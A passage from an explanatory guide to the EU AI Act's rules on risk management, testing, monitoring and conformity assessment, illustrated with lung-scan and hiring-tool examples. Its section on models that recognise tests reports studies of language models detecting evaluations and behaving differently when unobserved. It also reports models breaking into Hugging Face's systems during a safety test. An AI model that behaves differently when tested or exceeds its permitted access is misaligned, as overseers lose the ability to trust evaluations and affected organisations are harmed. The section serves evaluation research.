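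Providers can use the list as a first check, but Schnitzer and colleagues call it a minimum. The requirements don't explicitly address distribution shift, which occurs when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. A provider that worked only from the list might overlook a shift like the one caused by the new scanner in the table above. The classification also depends on judgement. All four raters were AI specialists from the same institution, and they agreed least often about which requirements concerned AI-specific risks.

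### Design first, warnings last

Article 9(5) requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must then add protective measures against the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training.

| Type of measure | Metal press | Scan software |
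|---|---|---|
| Design | An opening too narrow for a hand | A lower alarm threshold, or more training scans of older patients |
| Protective measure | A light beam that stops the press when a hand crosses it | A check that withholds the result when a scan is blurred |
| Information and training | A warning sign and a safety course | An instruction to read every scan |

Machine builders have long worked in this order. A narrow opening protects tired and alert workers equally well, whereas a sign protects only people who read it and obey every time. *Safety of machinery* (2024), a page by the Estonian standards body EVS, describes ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery, as a methodology for achieving safety in design. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, uses the same order and adds training to the last step.

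The AI Act took its approach to risk control from medical device law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, found that the Commission's 2021 proposal closely followed the wording of the EU regulation on medical devices. The draft standard prEN 18228 also has a chapter on the "hierarchy of risk control" and takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the medical device standard for risk management.

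Regulators have disagreed about how far a warning should count as reducing risk. Under European annexes to the 2012 edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers were not to count information given to users as a reduction in risk. Article 9 has no such rule, so a provider could claim that its instructions make the system safer, but it should have to provide evidence that people follow them.

Design changes are also less straightforward in AI than in machinery. Narrowing the opening of a press makes it safer without creating much danger elsewhere, but a change that prevents one type of error in a trained model often causes more of another.

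### Reducing missed cancers

Suppose the provider lowers the scan software's alarm threshold. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%, and specificity falls from 95% to 90%.

| Per 100,000 scans | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 100 | 50 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| All flagged scans | 5,850 | 10,850 |
| Share of flagged scans that show cancer | 15% | 9% |

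The software now misses half as many cancers, but it raises 99 more false alarms for each additional cancer it finds. Most false alarms end when a radiologist looks at the scan and dismisses the flag. Some lead to another scan, and a few to a biopsy, in which the needle can collapse a lung. Radiologists who see ten false alarms for every real one may also start dismissing flags too quickly.

The provider could lower the threshold further. If this raised sensitivity to 97% and reduced specificity to 80%, misses would drop to 30 but false alarms would rise to 19,800. Each additional cancer detected would bring 495 more false alarms. If the threshold were so low that the software flagged every scan, it would miss no cancers but would be useless.

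Lowering a threshold is always technically feasible, so "as far as technically feasible" can't sensibly mean that a provider must reduce one hazard regardless of the effect on others. Article 9(5) supports this reading because it also requires the overall residual risk to be acceptable.

The provider keeps the threshold at 95% sensitivity and adds a protective measure. The software now returns "not assessed" for badly blurred scans that it would otherwise clear. This affects 3,000 scans a year, which contain 20 of the 50 cancers the software still missed. The provider also puts a warning beside every cleared scan, saying that the scan may still show a tumour and that a radiologist must read it.

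The effect of these measures depends on what the radiologists do. Suppose they confirm every cancer the software flags and find the tumour in 60% of the other scans with cancer that they read. Suppose also that, under foreseeable misuse, they skip half of the cleared scans but read all those marked "not assessed".

| Version | Cancers the software clears | Undetected if radiologists read every scan | Undetected if they skip half of the cleared scans |
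|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Lower threshold | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Lower threshold and "not assessed" | 30 | 20 | 29 |

The protective measure makes no difference when radiologists read every scan, because they would have read the blurred scans anyway. When they skip some scans, it keeps six cancers from going undetected. A provider that considered only the intended use would see no reason to add it.

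The warning might persuade radiologists to read every scan, which would reduce the undetected cancers from 29 to 20. The provider has no basis for claiming that reduction until it has observed how radiologists respond to the warning.

### A draft standard without risk levels

The draft standard prEN 18228 is meant to help providers judge whether a remaining risk, such as 29 undetected cancers a year, is acceptable. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, both for individual risks and for the overall residual risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Management is responsible for the policy for setting the criteria, and an annex covers the evidence behind them.

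The standard doesn't set acceptable risk levels, partly because it has to cover products as different as hiring software and lifts, and no single figure would suit them all. Another reason is that standards need requirements an assessor can verify. CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU*, a guide for electrotechnical standards, rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective, and "sufficiently safe" would have the same problem. An assessor can verify that a provider wrote down its criteria and applied them, but this doesn't show that the criteria were strict enough.

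The wording of the draft's scope changed before publication. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a draft that covered possible effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". The May version mentions only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property or the environment counts if it can affect any of these. The scope excludes risks to the provider's own business, which is sensible in a safety standard because a company might otherwise treat a lawsuit as the harm to avoid.

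Providers can't rely on the standard yet. The consultation opened on 7 May 2026, and the German standards body took comments until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists a publication date of 30 March 2027, about eight months before the rules for Annex III systems take effect. Publication could be delayed, since ETUC reported that a related draft on quality management received 1,288 comments and did not get enough votes in a consultation that closed in January.

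### What the provider has to argue

The following example entry from the scan software's risk management file assumes a study in which radiologists working without the software missed 200 of 1,000 cancers.

> The hazard is that the software clears a scan that shows lung cancer. Before testing, we set the criterion that radiologists must overlook fewer cancers with the software than without it in every age group, even if they skip half of the cleared scans. Without the software, radiologists overlooked 200 of 1,000 cancers. With it, they overlook 20 if they read every scan and 29 if they skip half of the cleared ones. Of those 29, 17 are in patients aged 75 and over, compared with 90 without the software. The figures for the other age groups also fell. We rejected a lower threshold, which would reduce the software's misses from 50 to 30 (before the check for blurred scans) but add 9,900 false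 alarms. We judge the risk acceptable and will review this judgement if hospital data show more undetected cancers or if radiologists skip more than half of the cleared scans.

The provider would also need an entry for false alarms and an overall judgement that covers both hazards.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumption about skipped scans. Even if radiologists skipped every cleared scan, they would overlook 38 cancers, far fewer than 200. The comparison with unaided radiologists is easier to challenge. If the study used inexperienced doctors, the software would look better than it is. An authority could also ask why the provider didn't compare its product with a competitor's that misses fewer cancers.

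The provider should date the criterion and the reasons for it. After a patient has died, the danger tends to look more obvious than it did before, an effect the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. A dated record lets a court judge the decision by what the provider knew at the time. The record also makes it harder for the provider to pick a criterion after seeing which ones the product can meet.

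### The dispute over "acceptable"

While the AI Act was being negotiated, one main view was that a provider must reduce risk as far as possible, whatever the cost. The other was that it may stop when further measures would be unreasonable.

The Commission's 2021 AI proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. EU medical device law uses the same phrase, but adds that manufacturers must not worsen the balance between benefit and risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that the Commission left this qualification out of the AI proposal, and the omission suggested a stricter rule.

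Medical device makers had already faced a strict reading of "as far as possible". ISO 14971 had treated the phrase much like "as low as reasonably practicable", a test that takes cost into account. The Commission objected in 2010, and a later European version of the standard did not allow "economic considerations". According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, the industry group for notified bodies reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised companies to keep their cost analysis in a separate document.

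Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the strict rule was unworkable and encouraged companies to hide their real reasons. They prefer a test of reasonableness based on the law of negligence, which considers how likely and how severe a harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much it would reduce the activity's usefulness. For example, a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent most road deaths, but hardly anyone would want it because driving would be much less useful.

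The strict rule also has advantages. It makes clear to companies that they can't trade safety for profit, and it gives them less room to interpret every uncertainty in their own favour, a danger that Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept is real. But they argue that in practice a company would meet the strict rule by showing that it followed the "state of the art", and that large technology companies could influence what that means. Their example is Google, which, to compete with OpenAI, planned in early 2023 to "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept.

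One suggested compromise is to require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a provider omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose a better image check costs €300,000 a year and prevents harm valued at €200,000. If costs and benefits were simply compared, the provider could omit the check. Under the compromise, it would probably have to pay for the check, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit.

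The final law took wording from both sides:

| Issue | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | As far as technically feasible |
| Residual risk | Judged acceptable | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | Judged to be acceptable |
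| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved "when relevant" | Not mentioned |
| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against risk measures | Not mentioned |

The limit in Article 9(3) to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce came from the Council, which represents the member states.

Some legal scholars think these changes allow a provider to stop when the next measure would cost more than the harm it prevents. They point to the removal of "as far as possible", the word "appropriate" and the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation. But legislators considered the words "reasonably judged" and left them out, and an expensive measure can still be technically feasible. Martin Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for not weighing a system's risks against its benefits.

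The wording of Article 9 supports the cost argument less for design measures than for protective measures and training. Design changes are required as far as "technically feasible", so a provider can't easily reject one on price alone, whereas the other measures are required only "where appropriate". The maker of the scan software can also cite medical device law, which already requires it to weigh benefits against risks. A company that sells hiring software has no equivalent law to cite. The courts will have to settle the matter, and they can't apply Article 9 to any product before December 2027.

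### Risks to fundamental rights

The Act defines all risks as a probability combined with a severity. Providers can count undetected cancers, but it is less clear that they can treat discrimination or a violation of privacy in this way.

Suppose two hiring tools each screen 10,000 applicants, half of them women. Tool A wrongly rejects 200 qualified people, 100 women and 100 men. Tool B wrongly rejects 150, all of them women. If every wrongful rejection is equally severe, Tool B carries less risk even though it discriminates against women and Tool A does not.

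The provider could treat a discriminatory rejection as more severe. If it counts twice as much, Tool B scores 300 against Tool A's 200 and looks worse. If it counts only 1.2 times as much, Tool B scores 180 and still looks better. Which tool looks better therefore depends on a weight that cannot be measured.

In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that the AI Act differs fundamentally from EU rules on health or the environment because it covers hard-to-quantify threats to rights rather than scientifically measurable threats of physical harm. They therefore question what evidence the Commission had when it designed the law.

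One response is to define harm in a way that people can count. MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues (2024), in *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks*, treat any interference with a fundamental right as a harm and collect cases in which AI systems caused one. These cases show that such harms occur and that a provider can look for them in advance. They don't establish which harms are acceptable, because the law permits some interferences, such as the intrusion on privacy in a passport check.

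For rights that can be limited, EU law requires any interference to have a legal basis, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. How often an interference occurs doesn't determine whether it passes this test. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions, so a low probability can't make a violation acceptable.

Annex C of prEN 18228 deals with fundamental rights, including differences in how strongly the law protects them and criteria for acceptable interference. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and contains no requirements, so a provider could follow the standard without using the annex.

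Human rights organisations also use probability and severity. In December 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to the rights assessments that the Act requires from some deployers. According to ETUC, the guide calls for structured discussion of how severe and how likely the effects are, including with people who may be affected. In this approach, the two factors organise the discussion and don't have to be combined into a single score.

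The EU's rights agency, FRA, also thinks assessment is possible. FRA (2025), which draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, warned that AI can profoundly affect people's rights when authorities use it to decide who receives benefits or asylum. ETUC says the report shows that an approach based on fundamental rights is feasible.

Probability and severity help a provider decide which risks to rights to tackle first. Harms that are likely, serious and irreversible should come before rare and minor ones. But probability and severity are a poor basis for deciding that a remaining violation is acceptable. For the hiring tools, the provider should first establish whether the difference between women and men is lawful, and only then compare the number of wrongful rejections.

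Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that engineers or standards bodies have the expertise and legitimacy to decide alone which risks are acceptable. They wanted regulators to give guidance and affected groups to have a say. The final Article 9 doesn't require a provider to consult anyone outside the company, so the maker of a hiring tool can decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable without asking job applicants.

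## Testing and validation before and after sale

The maker of the lung-scan software claims in its risk file that radiologists who use the product will overlook far fewer cancers. That claim depends on tests, and a provider can make a weak product look good by testing it on easy scans. The AI Act therefore has rules on testing before sale and on collecting data afterwards.

### What the provider has to test

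Article 9(6) requires providers to test their systems to find the right measures against risks, and to make sure that each system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements. Providers can test at any stage of development but must do so before sale. Under Article 9(8), as the European Commission reproduces it, they must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose.

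A metric is what the provider measures, such as sensitivity. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", but the natural reading is a pass mark expressed as a rate, such as a sensitivity of at least 85%. Fixing both in advance prevents a provider from calculating many metrics and then setting the pass mark just below its best result.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of three properties throughout a system's life. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 15* page and gives an example of each property for the scan software.

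| Property | What Article 15 requires | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Provider declares the metrics and levels in the instructions | Compare flags with confirmed diagnoses |
| Robustness | System is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Feed it blurred scans and incomplete files |
| Cybersecurity | System resists outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | Pay specialists to tamper with scans and training data |

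Article 15 sets no figures but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Buscemi and colleagues list five kinds of test that fit the article, including deliberately causing faults while a system runs and checking whether its confidence scores match how often it is right.

Systems that keep learning after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data. For example, if a hospital recorded a scan as healthy whenever the software cleared it, and the provider retrained the software on those records, the software would learn to clear scans showing cancers like those it had missed.

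Tampering with scans is a realistic threat. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues trained a program to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours and judged 94% of the scans with removed tumours to be healthy.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Article 15's rules on both properties. The wording is one difficulty, because requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" suggests a maximum effort, while security measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

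In July 2026 the European Union confirmed that high-risk AI systems meeting the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on digital products, also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the maker of the scan software can't use this rule.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which tests whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which tests whether it works for its purpose.

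Suppose the specification for the scan software requires it to flag 90% of the areas that doctors marked as suspicious in a set of test scans. The software does so and passes verification. But biopsies later show that some of the marked areas were scars and some unmarked ones were cancer. The software could therefore meet its specification and still miss many tumours. Validation would compare its flags with confirmed diagnoses in the kind of patients that hospitals scan.

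The term "validation data" causes confusion. Machine-learning developers and the AI Act both use it for the data on which developers adjust a model during development, so good results on that data don't validate the product. Evidence that validates the product has to come from test data that played no part in building it.

### How many cancers a test needs

Suppose the provider tests the software, at its original alarm threshold, on scans from 50 patients with lung cancer. The software finds 45 of the cancers, so its measured sensitivity is 90%. With another 50 such patients it might have found 42 or 48, and its true sensitivity could be well above or below 90%.

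A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the provider repeated the test many times with new patients and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a formula in 1927 that works well for percentages near 0 or 100:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here n is the number of cancers in the test, p is the share the software found, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the software found 45 of 50 cancers, the formula gives (0.938 ± 0.092) / 1.077.

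| Cancers in the test | Found | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval | Supports a floor of 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 79% to 96% | No |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% | Yes, just |

If the provider wants to declare that sensitivity is at least 85%, the smaller test isn't enough, because its result is compatible with a sensitivity of 79%. The larger test only just supports the claim. Its interval starts at 85.06%, and with one more missed cancer it would have started at 84.5%. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson formula puts the lower end just below 85% for the same result of 180 out of 200. The provider should therefore choose the formula before testing, along with the metric and the pass mark.

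A test of this size is also risky for the provider, because a good product would often fail it. Software with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would find at least 180 of 200 cancers only a little more than half the time. With 500 cancers, the software would need to find 441 to support the same minimum sensitivity, and it would succeed about nine times in ten.

Large overall samples can hide small ones. If the 200 cancers are spread over the age groups in the same proportions as in the instructions for use, the results might look like this:

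| Age | Cancers in the test | Found | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 55 to 74 | 100 | 94 | 94% | 88% to 97% |
| 75 and over | 80 | 68 | 85% | 76% to 91% |

Only the middle group's results support a floor of 85%. To support that floor for patients under 55, the provider would need about 200 cancers in that age group, which means 60,000 scans, since only one in 300 of those patients has cancer. For patients aged 75 and over, no sample with a measured sensitivity of 85% can support a floor of 85%, and a floor of 80% would require about 260 cancers. The same arithmetic applies to sex, ethnicity and type of scanner, although testing by ethnicity requires sensitive personal data, which raises a separate legal problem.

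Providers usually save effort by adding known cancer cases to the test set. This is reasonable for measuring sensitivity if the added cases are typical, but it distorts other figures, such as the share of flagged patients who have cancer. In a test with 200 cancer patients and 200 healthy ones, the software would flag 180 of the cancer patients and 10 of the healthy ones, so 95% of those flagged would have cancer, compared with 15% in ordinary use.

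### Why good test results fail in use

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which patients were tested. It applies to future patients only if they resemble the tested ones, and in hospitals they often don't.

In external validation, researchers test a model on data from a place that played no part in its development. Many report the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

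*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), by Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng, reviewed studies of 86 algorithms. On outside data, 81% did worse than on their developers' own data, and 24% scored lower by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Peter Mikhael and colleagues (2023) tested Sybil, a model that predicts lung cancer from a single CT scan. For cancer within a year, its AUC was 0.92 on test scans from the trial that supplied the training data, 0.86 at a hospital in Boston and 0.94 at one in Taiwan. A hospital therefore can't tell from the developer's figure whether a model will do better or worse on its own scans.

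Choosing between products is also difficult because their performance can vary. Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran four commercial tools on chest X-rays from the same 2,040 Danish patients, and the tools' sensitivity for a collapsed lung ranged from 63% to 90%.

The best-documented failure is a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, sold the model and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. But Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

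A later study of the same model shows how leakage can inflate test results. Leakage occurs when a test gives a model information that would be unavailable or useless in practice. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, the order goes into the patient's record, and a model that reads the record can "predict" what the doctor already suspects. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after doctors already suspected sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

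Leakage can also come from carelessly splitting data. If one scan of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model may score well by recognising the patient's ribs. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. A provider can reduce this risk by splitting data by patient and keeping all data from at least one hospital out of training.

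Conditions also change after a good test. Wong and colleagues found that when Covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals in 2020, daily alerts from Epic's model rose by 43%, even though nobody had changed the model and the number of patients fell by 35%.

### Testing in real conditions before sale

Article 60 lets a provider try out an unfinished high-risk system in real use. Its main conditions are:

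- The market surveillance authority approves a test plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval unless national law rules that out.
- The provider registers the test.
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, with an exception for some police uses.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they can reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

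The original article covered only Annex III uses such as hiring. The current wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, also covers medical devices and other products regulated by the laws in Section A of Annex I. The maker of the scan software must still follow the separate rules on clinical studies of medical devices.

A real-world test would include the blurred scans and hurried radiologists that a curated test set leaves out. But the time limit is a problem because a missed tumour may take more than a year to be discovered. Hospitals that together scan 10,000 patients in six months would also see only about 100 cancers, too few for a measured sensitivity of 90% to establish that the true sensitivity is at least 85%.

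For vehicles, machinery and other Section B products, the European Union added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow tests in real-world conditions and on what terms. National rules must include most of Article 60's safeguards, but they need not require that people can reverse or disregard the system's outputs. This omission was probably deliberate, because some outputs, such as an emergency stop, cannot be reversed.

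### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still meets the requirements. The provider must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to impose a standard template for this plan. Since July 2026, it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to their organisation.

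Monitoring can miss a serious fault if the provider tracks the wrong measure. The sample instructions for the scan software rely on a monthly check that the share of flagged scans stays between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new scanner reduced sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the software would miss 200 cancers a year instead of 100. But because most flags are false alarms, the share of flagged scans would only fall from 5.85% to 5.75%, and the check would not detect the problem.

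Asking radiologists to reread a sample of cleared scans isn't much better. In 1,000 such scans they would expect to find about one cancer before the change and two after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The provider needs to link cleared scans to later diagnoses, for example through a cancer registry. That takes months and depends on hospitals, and Article 72 doesn't oblige them to supply every diagnosis the provider wants.

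Recalls in the United States suggest that early monitoring is worthwhile. Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI medical devices authorised there, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Problems that appear so soon were probably present at the time of sale. A provider might fix them with planned updates, which fall under the rules on conformity assessment.

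### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authority of the member state concerned about any serious incident. It must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines run from when it learns of the incident:

| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
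| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that would affect the search for causes. Since the July 2026 amendment, a provider whose high-risk system runs on the provider's own general-purpose model usually reports to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information on to the national authority.

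For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries and deaths. A death after a missed tumour would be reported under device law, while proof that the software consistently worked less well for one ethnic group might be reported under Article 73.

Both systems work best for sudden, visible accidents. A hospital that discovers one missed tumour may put it down to the known error rate, and in most single cases that is correct. A woman rejected by a hiring tool can't see that it rejected other women too. Reports to the American regulator have a similar gap. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports of adverse events for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and a handful of devices accounted for nearly all of them. The other devices probably caused more harm than was reported.

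### Systems with no single purpose

The provider of the scan software can collect chest scans and compare the software's flags with diagnoses. A general-purpose language model has no equivalent test set, and the kind of pass mark Article 9(8) requires would mean very little for "general assistance".

The AI Act mainly requires general-purpose AI to be tested for the specific use it is put to. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model has to test the tool on job applications. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the testing duties. The chatbot's original provider must then help. In July 2026 the European Union specified that this help includes, where relevant, information on known failures and technical access for testing and validation.

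The original developer can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that does so anyway has to test a system it didn't build, with no right to the developer's help. Choosing another product would be safer, but small employers may not notice the statement.

### Models that recognise tests

Product testing relies on the product behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial.

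The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Models don't always write such thoughts down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the institute's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. An evaluator who searches a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test will therefore underestimate how common such suspicion is.

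The 96% figure measures how often the model suspected a test while it was being tested. It doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and it doesn't include how often the model suspected a test in ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion couldn't help the model tell tests from ordinary work, and its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

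Experiments on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test have had mixed results. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested and less when researchers added it. This suggests that ordinary tests make such models look safer than they are. By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found that all six did worse in the tests.

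Hsu and Arnesen also tried to find the cause. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved the results when the information was correct and worsened them when it was false. The models with the largest gaps also misidentified the purpose most often. At least in these tasks, a model's interpretation of the test's purpose therefore seems to matter more than the mere suspicion that it is being tested.

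Either way, the test result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use, and a larger sample doesn't solve this. Ten thousand test questions give a narrow confidence interval only for how the model behaves when questioned in that way. If a high-risk system built on such a model behaved worse outside tests, an authority could argue that it fails the requirement in Article 9(6) to "perform consistently" for its intended purpose, but would need evidence from real use to prove it.

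One remedy evaluators have proposed is to make tests indistinguishable from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking conversations from an earlier model's real use, with identifying details removed, and having the new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time.

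Testing with simulated replies requires a predecessor with similar users, so it is less useful for a new kind of product. Rare failures are also hard to measure this way. If 30,000 simulated replies contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. At that rate, a service that produces 100 million replies a day would have 10,000 failures daily.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. Evaluators could also suppress this recognition by altering the model's internal signals and see whether its behaviour gets worse. The altered model differs slightly from the one on sale, so any bad behaviour might come from the alteration. Even so, a product that does well both with and without the alteration deserves more trust than one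 that has only passed the ordinary test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains where each falls short. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, outside staff are also spending six weeks from November examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception and manipulation.

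Testing takes time, and some testers said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they were getting far less time before each release. Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

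## Conformity assessment: who checks, and what a certificate shows

The maker of the lung-scan software has documented the product, reduced its risks and tested it, but so far only the company's own staff have judged the results. In a conformity assessment, someone decides whether this evidence meets the legal requirements. The provider makes that decision itself for most uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, while a notified body makes it for most regulated products.

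### The decision path in Article 43

Under Article 43, the conformity assessment procedure for a high-risk system depends on why the system is high-risk. The table combines the rules for Annex III uses on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the July 2026 rules for products.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Who decides whether it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and exam scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | Provider |
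| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or outside assessment (Annex VII) | Provider or notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | Outside assessment (Annex VII) | Notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, even if they also have an Annex III use | Procedure in the sector's own law, extended to the AI Act's requirements | Usually a notified body |
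| Products under Section B, such as vehicles | Sector's own approval rules | Depends on the sector |

Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and checks its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also confirms that its development work and monitoring match the documentation. A company that sells hiring software can then sign its own declaration of conformity and put the software on the market without review by a notified body. The Commission can move such uses to the stricter procedure without new legislation, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

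In a few cases a public authority is responsible for the assessment. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Under the July 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for assessing some systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, but the European Union told the Commission to have notified bodies do these assessments. The provider pays the notified bodies directly.

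### The scan software's route to the CE mark

A quality management system is a set of written procedures that a company follows when it designs, tests or changes a product. Article 17 requires procedures for data management, testing, risk management and incident reporting, among other things, and a statement of which managers are responsible for what. The maker of the scan software already has such a system under medical device law and can add the AI procedures to it.

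The software follows the assessment procedure in device law, with parts of Annex VII added. For a version that goes on sale in September 2028, the main steps would be:

1. The company applies to one notified body and declares that it has not made the same application to another.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system.
3. The notified body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it has full access to the training, validation and test data.
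4. If the evidence is too thin, the notified body can demand more tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
5. The notified body issues a certificate or refuses with reasons.
6. The company signs the declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the device.
7. The notified body audits the company periodically and can test the software again.

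According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, assessors can inspect the trained model itself only if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and they must give reasons. This limit matters little for the scan software, because an assessor can learn a great deal by running it on scans the company has never seen, but it matters more for a product built on a language model that may detect when it is being tested.

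If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the company must retrain the model before it applies again. This could delay the company by months, so a sensible company will check its data long before step 1.

The declaration in step 6 might read:

> We declare under our sole responsibility that our chest scan software, version 3.0, complies with Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 on artificial intelligence and Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices, and that our processing of personal data complies with the GDPR. We applied the standard EN 18286:2026. Notified body 0000 assessed the software and issued certificate 12345. Signed in Lyon on 4 September 2028 by A. Martin, managing director.

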